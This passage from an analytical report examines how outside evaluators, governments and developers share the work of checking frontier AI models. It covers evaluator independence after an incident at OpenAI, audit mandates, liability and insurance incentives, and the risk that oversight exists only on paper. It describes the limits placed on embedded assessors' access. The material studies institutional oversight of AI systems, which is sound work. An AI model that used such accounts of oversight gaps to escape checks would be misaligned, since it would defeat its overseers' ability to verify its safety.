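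An incident can also make outsiders more cautious. METR and Redwood told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They said they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Their concern is understandable, since a harsh report could lead a developer to refuse an investigation next time. But it means the investigators can't be entirely independent of the voluntary arrangement they are trying to protect.

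Legal mandates would remove some of that pressure by making outside work compulsory. Illinois's future audit rule guarantees at least one kind of private check, though some developers may treat it as a substitute for deeper reviews. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the weaknesses of the California and New York laws and the case for auditing organisations instead of individual models. CNBC reports that Massachusetts is also considering independent safety evaluations.

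The federal FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers and so push most strongly towards private audit under government oversight. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that its sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The measures might be easier to pass as a separate bill, though five original cosponsors are far short of a majority. Brundage and colleagues suggest more modestly that governments require audits of the AI they buy for uses such as health and defence. That wouldn't affect a developer that sells nothing to governments.

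Liability gives developers a financial reason to find faults before somebody is hurt. But an outside audit can help either side in court, so some developers may prefer advice that stays inside the company. Auditors also fear lawsuits, because a small organisation could face claims far larger than its fees. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will refuse to assess the riskiest systems, and they recommend limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

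Customers and insurers could push developers towards audits without any mandate, as The Decoder suggests. Suppose an insurer charges an unaudited developer $20 million a year but one with an AAL-2 audit only $17 million. The $3 million saving would cover a $1 million AAL-2 audit but not a $4 million AAL-3 audit. Insurers may not offer such discounts, however, and some have instead excluded AI-related harm from their policies altogether. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for ordinary business uses of AI than for the poorly understood risks of developing frontier models. Insurers may therefore create a large market for modest audits but not for the ones that matter most for catastrophic risk.

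| Condition | Likely push | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Shallower access for outsiders, or exclusive evaluators | Developers deepen access for evaluators that also serve their rivals |
| Release speed | More testing of models in-house | Outsiders get more time even as releases come closer together |
| Scarce experts | A smaller share for evaluators and governments | Their expert staff grow faster than developers' safety teams |
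| Automated evaluation | More in-house testing at first | Outsiders' automated tests regularly find faults that developers' own tests missed |
| Serious incidents | More outside and government checking | A developer cuts outsiders' access after an incident and suffers no loss of business or legal penalty |
| Legal mandates | A guaranteed minimum of private audit | Developers drop voluntary reviews and do less outside work overall |
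| Liability and insurance | More private audit | Insurers accept developers' own reports, or refuse cover whatever an audit finds |

Most of these conditions would change the size or depth of a part before they removed it. Leaks are the most likely exception, because a single proven theft of secrets by an evaluator could lead several developers to end embedded work within weeks. A shortage of experts would normally reduce that work gradually.

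### When the mix exists only on paper

Developers, outside evaluators and governments could all keep checking models while the latter two relied on the developer's own tests. Suppose a developer's tests miss 20 of every 100 faults. An outside evaluator with its own methods misses 30% of those 20, leaving six, and a government institute misses half of the six, leaving three. If the evaluator and the institute only read the developer's results, all 20 faults remain. The public would see the same three names on the model's safety documents in both cases.

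OpenAI's new agreements have some features of this nominal mix. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can contact the embedded assessors, but the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

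OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The agreements also give the assessors some independence. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, and Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce will in one sense be relying on the developer's tests, but an outsider who finds an important gap in them could do more good than one who runs a single extra test. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. If that assessment does not happen, or its access is no broader, OpenAI's stated expectation of deeper relationships will look much less convincing.

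Outsiders can test a developer's evidence even when they depend on it. Reuters reports that researchers in the Hugging Face investigation noticed gaps in the data they had received, and that OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts on their last visit. Less persistent investigators might have published conclusions from the incomplete set. Government testers also risk drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence when they see only the models and records that a developer selects.

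Employees and outsiders would probably disagree rarely if the mix of assurance were only nominal, but also if the developer's tests were very good. An outsider can help distinguish these cases by picking a sample of the developer's tests and repeating them with its own staff and tools. Brundage and colleagues ask for this kind of check at AAL-2.
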